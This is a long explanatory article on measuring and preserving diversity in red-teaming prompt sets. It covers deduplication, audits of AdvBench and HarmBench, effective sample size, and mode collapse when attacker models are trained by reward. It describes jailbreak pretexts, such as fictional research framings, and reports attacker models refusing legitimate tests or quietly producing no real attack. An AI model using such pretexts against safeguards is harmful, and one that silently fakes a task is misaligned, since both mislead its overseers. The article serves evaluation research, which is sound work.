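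MinHash still misses most paraphrases. In a benchmark of copied agent skills, *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) found that 96% of the pairs MinHash flagged were real copies, but it missed about a third of all copies. Among copies that shared little wording, it found only 19%. MinHash can also remove prompts that aren't duplicates. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents a dataset of millions of image-generation prompts, rejected it because model-written prompts often share a sentence pattern but differ in a few important details.

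### Similar meaning

The usual next step is to compute an embedding for each prompt and treat two prompts as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a paper on varying benchmark questions, calls 0.85 a widely recognised cut-off. But Golchin and Wetter, whose *Intent Laundering* contains the best-known audit of safety datasets, say that no threshold is universally accepted.

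Recent papers use different similarity thresholds, which supports Golchin and Wetter. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of factual questions, uses 0.77 with Google's Gemini embeddings because that value worked well on its data. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims, uses 0.70 to remove repetition within its training data but 0.90 to remove training claims that resemble test claims. A threshold chosen for one embedding model may be far too strict or too loose for another, so a reported threshold of 0.85 is not very informative unless the embedding model is also named.

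People can settle the doubtful cases, but they normally read only what a program has flagged, because even AdvBench's 520 requests form 134,940 pairs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, first used embeddings to remove near-duplicates, which left 368 queries from real conversations. A manual review then cut these to 322 by removing the remaining near-duplicates and some mislabelled non-English examples.

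A language model can read many more prompts than a person can, but it is less reliable when the categories are fine-grained. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label attacks and compared its labels for 300 of them with one author's. The model and the author gave exactly the same broad classes to 87% of these attacks, but exactly the same techniques to only 56%. A tester who counted two prompts as duplicates whenever their technique labels matched would therefore make many mistakes.

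### How grouping changes the count

Once a program has found similar pairs, it still needs a rule for turning them into a count. Suppose the library's testers have five prompts:

1. Who killed the baker in the novel?
2. Who found the baker in the novel?
3. Who found the novel?
4. Who borrowed the novel?
5. Which neighbour borrowed the novel?

Let the embeddings be arrows in a plane, each 20 degrees from the next. Neighbouring prompts then have a similarity of 0.94, prompts two steps apart 0.77, and the first and last only 0.17. With a threshold of 0.9, common rules give very different results:

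| Rule | Distinct prompts | Share redundant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any prompt with at least one partner is a duplicate | 0 | 100% |
| Single-link: a prompt joins a group if it is close to any member | 1 | 80% |
| Greedy pass that begins with prompt 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Greedy pass in the order listed | 3 | 40% |
| Complete-link: every pair in a group must be close | 3 | 40% |

Single-link grouping can put two unlike prompts in the same group if a chain of similar prompts connects them. It has grouped a question about a murder with a question about a neighbour's loans, although the two test different rules. A tester who kept only one prompt from that group would drop a type of harm from the set. Such chains become more likely as a set grows, because new prompts fill the gaps between old ones.

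A greedy pass goes through the prompts in order and drops any that are too similar to one already kept. *EUDAIMONIA* does this in a fixed order, so the result is repeatable, but a different order could leave a different number of prompts.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), an audit of tools for AI agents, counts every tool that has at least one near-duplicate and warns that a different definition would change the count. Mistakes in earlier stages can also distort the results. A previous version of the audit missed exact copies in different files, which inflated one of its figures by fourteen percentage points.

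### The audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

In February 2026, Golchin and Wetter used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, to compare every pair of requests within AdvBench and within the 200 "standard" behaviours of HarmBench. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request was above the threshold. As a control, they drew random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

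Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-identical to another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% are even at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench has far fewer near-duplicates, with 16% of it duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its control.

For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter set the threshold at 0.9 and kept one request from each group. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests and all 200 from HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench because they combined automated comparison with manual checks and merged requests for the same behaviour, however different the wording. The 207 requests therefore still include many requests for the same behaviour in different words.

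About 57 of AdvBench's 520 requests (11%) have no close partner, which is close to Mazeika and colleagues' 58 behaviours only by coincidence. The 57 exclude every behaviour that AdvBench repeats in similar words, while the 58 include those behaviours.

### Models, people or templates?

The difference may arise because a language model wrote most of AdvBench, while people designed HarmBench. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that model-written sets tend to be repetitive, and pointed out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions.

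Topic and sentence pattern explain part of the difference the audit found between harmful requests and mathematics problems. People wrote both HarmBench and GSM8K, yet the duplicated share is more than four times as high in HarmBench. Harmful requests draw on a small vocabulary and often begin the same way, which can bring their embeddings closer together whoever writes them. Set size also has a small effect, because each item in a larger set has more possible matches. The control's duplicated share was 3.5% with 200 problems and about 6% with 520.

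However, neither subject matter nor size explains why about 89% of AdvBench prompts have a near-duplicate at the 0.85 threshold and only 16% of HarmBench prompts do. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, and the effect of size is too small. That leaves some mixture of the model and how the researchers used it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the AdvBench paper, each call gave the model only hand-written examples, so it could easily repeat prompts from earlier calls. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, curated HarmBench as a list of distinct behaviours.

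Other collections suggest that the procedure matters at least as much as the author. In two other model-written sets, Mazeika and colleagues found 100 distinct behaviours among the 100 instructions in MaliciousInstruct and 390 among the 390 questions in a set by Shen and colleagues.

*PHANTOM* (2026), a set of nearly 30,000 attacks that combine text and images, allows a closer comparison because the same version of Qwen3.5 wrote the text for two of its attack methods. The audit measured redundancy as the share of prompts that would be removed if only one were kept from each complete-link group. Redundancy was roughly 9 to 12% for the two methods together at thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90. For IDEATOR alone, one of the two, it was 1.8% at 0.80 and 0.2% at 0.90. The attack method therefore made a large difference to redundancy, even though the same model wrote the text.

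Text similarity also captures only part of how varied this set is. PHANTOM averages almost four attacks for each of its 7,826 different intents, and most attacks that repeat an intent evidently differ enough in wording to pass the test. The audit left out another method, MML, because all its prompts use one template and hide the request in the image, so their text is almost 100% similar whatever they ask for.

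People also repeat themselves, especially when they have a reason to. The original SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and *SimpleQA Verified* suggests that poorly designed incentives for the question writers are the likely cause. In the prompt-injection competition mentioned above, 64% of the submissions were exact copies of others.

Duplicates can also spread between datasets. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many datasets contained duplicated entries, and they made sure that each of their own 100 behaviours was unique. But they took 18% of the behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and its predecessor, so results on the three benchmarks are not independent. By contrast, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), an audit of datasets for training and testing malicious-prompt detectors, found no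 harmful prompts among the 10.5% that had exact copies in another dataset.

### The statistical cost

Near-duplicates make a measured failure rate look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester runs N prompts and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true failure rate is p, each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of N independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/N.

Now suppose the prompts come in groups of m near-duplicates, and the correlation between two results from the same group is ρ. Each prompt has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the average becomes

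[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

which is the variance for a smaller number of independent prompts:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 520 prompts fall into groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 520/4.6, or about 113. For a failure rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from about 7–13% to about 4–16%. An interval that wide could easily hide a real difference between two models.

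A correlation of 0.9 is a strong assumption. It means that if one prompt in a group succeeds, any other has a 91% chance of succeeding, but if one fails, that chance is only 1%. The effective sample size would be 173 with a correlation of 0.5, and 289 with 0.2.

Writing more rewordings barely helps if the correlation is high. If the tester expanded each of the 104 groups from five prompts to 50, the set would grow to 5,200 prompts, but its effective size would rise only from 113 to 115.

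Real groups vary in size, and large ones account for most of the loss in effective sample size. In the formula, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by N. *FUSE* treats its 200 queries as 162 effective ones, one per group, and concludes that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That correction is too small if near-copies nearly always get the same result and the score is still an average over all 200 queries. The published group sizes give an m of 2.43, so with perfect correlation the effective sample would be only 82 queries, and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

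According to the same audit, duplicates change the expected average only if the repeated requests are easier or harder than the rest. Bomb requests make up 4.6% of AdvBench, but would make up 1.7% if each of the 58 behaviours counted equally.

### When to keep near-duplicates

Removing near-duplicates does harm when the target model would have replied to them differently. A model that refuses a request may comply with a slightly reworded version, and a tester who had deleted that version would miss this. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), which tested open models on 100 AdvBench requests, reports an extreme case in which a single-character change is enough to break a model's alignment.

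Mazeika and colleagues accept that different phrasings of a request can be highly informative, although HarmBench leaves the rephrasing to the attack method. Removing repeated requests therefore makes sense for a list of goals, but requires more care with a set of finished attacks.

The right test also depends on which kind of diversity the tester wants to keep. ASB, one of the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis merged, combines 400 requests with five attack templates to make 2,000 prompts. Grouping these by request could leave only 400 prompts and lose most of the variety in style, while grouping them by template could leave only five and lose nearly all the variety in meaning.

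If a tester removes duplicates, which prompt they keep can bias the results. Golchin and Wetter chose one at random from each group. In part of its clean-up, *SimpleQA Verified* kept questions that were difficult for leading models, which makes the test harder. Keeping attacks that had worked before would similarly raise the attack success rate.

Keeping all the prompts and labeling the groups is often safer. *MaliciousSkillBench* similarly groups skills that share a template. It uses the groups to audit the data and split it into training and test sets, but doesn't treat skills in the same group as the same attack. A red-teaming report could give both the average success rate within groups and the share of groups with at least one success. If one of five rewordings gets the library's chatbot to reveal an ending, the group's success rate is only 20%, but the chatbot still has a weakness to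 fix.

Testers can also estimate the correlation from the labelled results. If rewordings of a request often get different replies, the correlation is low, and each rewording provides almost as much statistical information as a new request.

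## Why do models repeat themselves before any attack training?

A tester who sends a language model the same instruction a thousand times will often get variations on a few prompts. This repetition starts before any attack training, because of how models learn to write and how testers query them. Rewarding the model for successful attacks then tends to narrow its output further. Safety training can also leave gaps, because a model may refuse to write any prompts about some kinds of harm.

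The evidence on refusal comes from red teaming, but nearly all the evidence on repetition comes from stories, jokes, survey answers and simple factual questions. That evidence does not show how large the effects are for red-teaming prompts.

### Drawing from a peaked distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random. The probability of a whole text y with d tokens is the product

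p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_d | y₁, …, y_{d−1})

Random draws give little variety if a few texts have most of the probability. Suppose an attacker model for the library's chatbot asks about the murderer 90% of the time, and 100 other requests share the remaining 10% equally. A thousand separate calls would produce about 900 questions about the murderer, and about 37 of the 100 other requests would never appear.

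Real models can be at least this predictable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59% of the stories in one GPT-4-generated dataset begin with "Once upon a time".

Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution, can reduce repetition but also makes nonsense more likely. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 90%, ten other sensible words share 5%, and 5,000 nonsensical words share the last 5%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cuts the most likely word's probability to about 26%. The ten sensible alternatives rise to only 8% in total, while the nonsensical words rise to 65%.

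Another common remedy is to discard all tokens ranked below some cut-off before sampling. To test it, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took a long list of candidate next tokens, let the model finish the text after each one, and had a judge model decide whether the result made sense. Usable tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with unusable ones, so any cut-off either kept unusable tokens or discarded usable ones. These losses compound over a long text. If a cut-off removes 10% of the usable continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 12% of the usable texts. The problem was slightly smaller in larger models.

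### Separate calls have no memory

A peaked distribution causes the most repetition when each call is independent, because the model has no access to its earlier answers and can't avoid them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate calls asking for one travel destination each produced only two different answers, while a single call asking for many destinations with probabilities produced 35.

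Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, gave eight models questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers to each question. When asked in separate calls, the models gave 10% of the correct answers on average. The share rose to 51% when the researchers kept asking within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, and to 64% when they asked for lists of 20. Seeing earlier answers didn't help every model equally. Claude 4 Sonnet gave only 20% of the correct answers in a continuing conversation, but 60% when it wrote lists.

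*Lost in the Request* (2026) reports the same problem in test prompts, although these were ordinary requests to email agents, not attacks. When the researchers asked a model for one rewrite of each request, it kept using the same stock opening. They then asked for six rewrites per call, each with a different framing from a menu, and favoured the one whose opening words they had kept least often so far. This selection takes earlier rewrites into account, which the model can't do because it has no memory of them. But it tracks only opening words, so it could still keep many prompts that repeat an idea.

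### Why training favours typical text

Developers usually train a chatbot on preferences. Raters compare or score replies, and the model learns to write replies that would score well. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They write the reward for reply y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

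where r_true is the real quality of the reply, π_ref is the probability that the model gave it before this training, and ε is noise. If α is above 0, typical text earns extra reward.

To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both replies had the same correctness score. They measured typicality with two models that had not been through preference training, and got α values of 0.57 and 0.65. A reply one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time, but GPT-4 rated the replies in one of them, so the bias there isn't purely human.

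Preference training can turn a small bias into a large one. It maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. The best possible solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so training raises their old probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Suppose the earlier model chose between three equally good questions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 3, these become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. A weaker penalty makes γ larger, which makes the most likely question even more likely.

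This mechanism is plausible, but it can't explain all the repetition. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu, an open model with published training stages. The mean pairwise distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example replies, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. The pattern also varies between model families. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which some families lost most of their diversity while learning from examples and others lost it during preference training.

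### The debate over homogeneity

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that testers may gain less variety than they hope from using several attacker models instead of one. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and collected 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. In the 25 models they report in detail, the average cosine similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

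Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They report that the replies from 25 models formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies and a weaver in 13.6%, with many rarer images in the rest. They also labelled 2,150 replies from 43 of the models in the original study, where a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. So the two-cluster description is wrong because the second cluster barely exists, but the replies still show little variety because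 one image dominates.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline matters more for anyone who measures prompt sets. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, although they describe this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so their similarity will easily exceed that level.

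A stricter baseline uses pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs were identified in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the stricter baseline, so answering the same request explains only part of the similarity.

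The same caution applies to attack prompts. If a tester asks for a hundred questions that might reveal the ending of a novel, the questions could have an average similarity of 0.7 and still express a hundred different ideas.

Neither team had a usable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them. The models may partly be reproducing a human habit, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The missing comparison matters a lot for claims about human creativity but less for testing, because a prompt set that makes the same request 80% of the time wastes most of its tests whether or not people would have repeated themselves as much.

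The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because the special sampling method had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the request also raises measured diversity. Their most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. On average, this raised the effective rank within each model from 17.4 to 28.9. Like the Vendi score, effective rank is an effective number computed from eigenvalues.

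The gain in ideas was less certain. Based on labels from a language model, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the model could classify, but the model could classify fewer replies than before. The team also didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good. A tester who tries the same trick should count distinct requests as well as measure distances between embeddings.

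### Models can also be too varied

Repetition is not the only way for a model to miss a target distribution. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match:

C = Σ p(y)², summed over all possible replies y

They divide the model's C by the C of the human data it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means that it is over-dispersed, or more varied than the people. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, their C is 0.5. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time has a C of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the ratio is 1.64.

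The team tested four small open models. On survey questions, three of them had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the team compared program structure instead of looking for exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did. Further training on human examples brought the ratios closer to 1 from both directions.

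These results concern models with two to four billion parameters, and no one in the study wrote attack prompts. They do show that repetition depends on the model and the task. They also raise the question of how varied a red-teaming set should be. A set that matched real attackers would repeat their favourite attacks, while a tester may want more of the rare ones. But an over-dispersed attacker model could fill a set with prompts that nobody would send.

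### Asking for several candidates with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a model which favours typical replies will give the typical joke when asked for one joke, but will give a spread of jokes when asked for a distribution, because that is the typical reply to such a request. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%, and lower thresholds generally gave more variety.

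On poems, stories and jokes, the method and its variants produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of separate requests. The method also kept the diversity of Tulu's poems at around 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for separate requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute, since a plain list already keeps the model's earlier answers in its context. The table compares the three ways of asking on several of the team's tests. Human raters scored pairs of texts for diversity from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

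| Way of asking | Correct answers found | Jokes, human rating | Stories, human rating | Poems, human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate requests | 10% | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
| Plain lists | 64% | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

Asking for a list provides nearly all the gain for factual answers and jokes. For stories and poems it adds little, and asking for probabilities makes more difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports the sceptical reading for short answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for a full list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

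The probabilities may be more useful when the goal is to imitate people. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the distribution of human answers when it predicted that distribution than when it answered the questions itself in ten runs. On text experiments, the median divergence was 0.11 for the prediction and 0.29 for the runs. The comparison is biased towards the prediction, because ten runs give only a rough distribution and were not meant to imitate a population.

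Zhang and colleagues also had two models write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, then trained three smaller models on the results. Average accuracy on maths tests was 32.8% before this training. Training on questions from separate requests lowered it to 30.6%, while lists raised it to 34.3% and verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. More varied questions evidently made better training data, but the experiment doesn't show whether more varied attack prompts would find more failures.

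In their closest test to adversarial writing, they asked GPT-4.1 for convincing but wrong solutions to 50 school maths problems. When they requested each solution separately, it gave a wrong one only 34% of the time, and most of its wrong solutions were alike. A version of verbalized sampling that included step-by-step reasoning raised the share of wrong solutions to 89% and made the errors more varied. Like an attack prompt, a deliberately wrong solution goes against what the model has learned to do, but it is harmless, so the model has no safety reason to refuse. None of these tests measured the diversity of red-teaming prompts, so the gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times may not apply to them.

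### When the generator refuses

Verbalized sampling is also unlikely to help testers get prompts on subjects that a model refuses to write about. Zhang and colleagues sent 353 harmful requests to six models, which refused 98.2% of them when asked directly and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. The similar rates are reassuring about the method's safety.

Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) give an early example of such a gap in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*. They wanted ChatGPT to write 20 harmful questions in each of 100 subject categories. For chemistry and political philosophy, ChatGPT failed in ten attempts, either raising a content warning or writing too few harmful questions, so they dropped both categories and published 1,960 questions instead of 2,000. The loss of chemistry is serious because some of the most dangerous requests a model can receive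 are about it.

This loss would hardly change the mean pairwise distance, which barely moves once a set has many kinds of prompt. Counting the prompts in each category would show the gap.

Refusal remains a problem for newer systems. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped develop a red-teaming agent at the security firm Dreadnode, says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refused legitimate tests because its underlying model judged the goal harmful. Leading models with strong safety training declined to produce attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Dreadnode team therefore used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

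Some refusals are harder to notice. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a system for attacks that unfold over a long conversation, requires its attacker model to fill in a form with a plan and the next prompt. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright, which stopped the run. At other times it filled in the form correctly but wrote no real attack, and a long, harmless conversation followed. A tester who recorded that conversation as a failed attack would wrongly conclude that the target had resisted one. Better instructions reduced these cases but did not make such models usable for the full test, so the researchers used only Qwen-3 models as attackers.

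Choosing a more compliant generator can fill the missing categories but doesn't prevent repetition. The model that wrote most of AdvBench had none of the usual restrictions and still produced many near-duplicates.

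## What does training an attacker to succeed do to diversity?

Training an attacker model by reward usually makes its prompts more successful and more alike. The reward depends only on the judge's score, not on how much a prompt resembles earlier ones.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximises the average reward, the ideal attacker writes only its highest-scoring prompt, or a few prompts if several tie. Any chance of writing a lower-scoring prompt reduces the average, so even an attacker that had tried every possible prompt would end up repeating the one that scored highest.

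### What a penalty for change can do

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard choice is the KL divergence, which compares the new probability π(y) of each output y with its old probability π₀(y):

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is 0 if training has changed nothing. With reward r(y) and a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL

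*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. It adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to make the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and the constant is the same for every output. Taking exponentials,

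π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

So the new probability is the old one times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula for preference training in the previous section is a version of this one in which the reward includes the raters' preference for typical text.

Suppose an attacker uses three types of prompt to try to get the library's chatbot to reveal an ending. Half its prompts ask directly, 30% use the tired-student excuse and 20% are formal letters. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so each type's average reward is its success rate, which is 0.2 for direct requests, 0.4 for the excuse and 0.5 for the letters.

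| | Direct question | Student excuse | Formal letter | Overall success rate | Effective number of types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 32% | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 34% | 2.9 |
| β = 0.2 | 23% | 37% | 41% | 40% | 2.9 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 17% | 83% | 48% | 1.6 |

The student excuse works nearly as well as the letter, but at β = 0.05 it gets only about a fifth of the letter's share. The formula multiplies the ratio between two types by exp(gap in reward / β), which here is exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. When β is small, the policy that maximizes the objective is therefore a collapsed one, whichever algorithm does the training.

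The table also shows that mild training can make the mix slightly more even, because the attacker's most common type was its least successful.

If two attacks earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In theory, then, training shouldn't favor either of two attacks that always work, but it also won't make the rarer one relatively more common. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a real model may still collapse. The model usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, and among the distributions it can represent, one that repeats a single reliable output may score better than a varied one that sometimes fails.

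A stronger KL penalty preserves more variety but makes the attacker less successful. *PISmith* (2026), a method for training prompt-injection attackers, splits the penalty into two parts. One encourages varied output, and the other pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that has not learned effective attacks. Testers who want successful attacks therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

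### The invisible questions

Perez and colleagues showed the trade-off in 2022 by training the same attacker with three penalty strengths. The loss was α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the loss for reward, with α set to 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. The table compares these three attackers with the untrained attacker and with one that had only learned to imitate questions that worked. Self-BLEU here is each question's highest overlap with a sample of 1,000 others, on a scale of 0 to 100, so higher values mean more repetition.

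| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Imitates successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

Lowering the penalty slightly, from 0.4 to 0.3, tripled the rate of offensive replies and cut the share of distinct three-word runs by more than half. The attackers rank in the same order on the paper's two other diversity measures.

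The attacker with the weakest penalty (α = 0.3) was the one that asked so often about being invisible. The paper prints eleven random questions from each attacker, and they suggest that as the penalty weakened, the sentence pattern narrowed before the topic did. At α = 0.4, two of the eleven questions begin with "If". At 0.35, all eleven do, but only two mention being invisible. At 0.3, all eleven begin with "If" and eight mention being invisible.

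The reward may also have reduced diversity. It was −ln(1 − p), where p is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. A reply rated 99% likely to be offensive therefore earns twice the reward of one rated 90%, although both count as failures of the target. The attacker could increase its reward by replacing questions that already worked with ones that drew more blatantly offensive replies.

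### One thriller after another

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the same problem with a newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one prompt in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful prompt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed prompt about −0.4. Training then pushes the attacker strongly towards whatever the successful prompt did. If all eight succeed with the same framing, every advantage is 0, so nothing pushes the attacker to try a different framing.

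The team at Microsoft first trained attackers alone, then alternated every ten steps between training an attacker and training a defender (a target model that learns to resist). Attack success rose sharply. One attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B went from a 23.3% success rate to 79.1% on held-out AdvBench requests. But over training, the attacks narrowed to a small set of framings.

The team tried two token-level remedies. The first, an entropy bonus adapted from *PISmith*, rewards the attacker for being less certain about its next token. They applied it to the first five tokens, where an attack's strategy usually takes shape. The second, OPEFO, rescales each token's contribution to the training update to keep total entropy constant. To compare them, the team trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 and had each write eight attacks per request.

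| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO had very little effect. The entropy bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent.

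Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel, both without a remedy and with OPEFO. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses. They regard these as surface variations on the same fictional or professional pretext. That is a judgement call, because they didn't test whether a target would refuse the novelist but help the course instructor.

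The comparison has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much training reduced diversity. The evidence of collapse comes from falling token entropy and from reading samples, not from counting framings.

### Why varied words can hide a single strategy

If each prompt uses exactly one strategy, the entropy of the attacker's output splits into two parts:

entropy of prompts = entropy of strategies + average entropy of wording within a strategy

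Nearly all of an attacker's entropy can easily come from wording. Suppose an attacker always uses the tired-student excuse but has four equally likely choices for each of 20 words. It can write about a trillion different prompts, and its entropy is 20 × ln 4, or 27.7. Another attacker chooses evenly among eight strategies but has only one prompt for each, so its entropy is ln 8, or 2.1. An entropy bonus would be much larger for the attacker with one excuse.

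Rewording also earns the bonus with less loss of reward, since a reworded thriller plot probably works about as well as the original, while a less reliable strategy earns less. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, as in *PISmith*, the optimum becomes π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β). The total probability of a strategy is then proportional to exp(r/β) times the number of ways to word it, which favors strategies with many possible wordings, such as the thriller plot.

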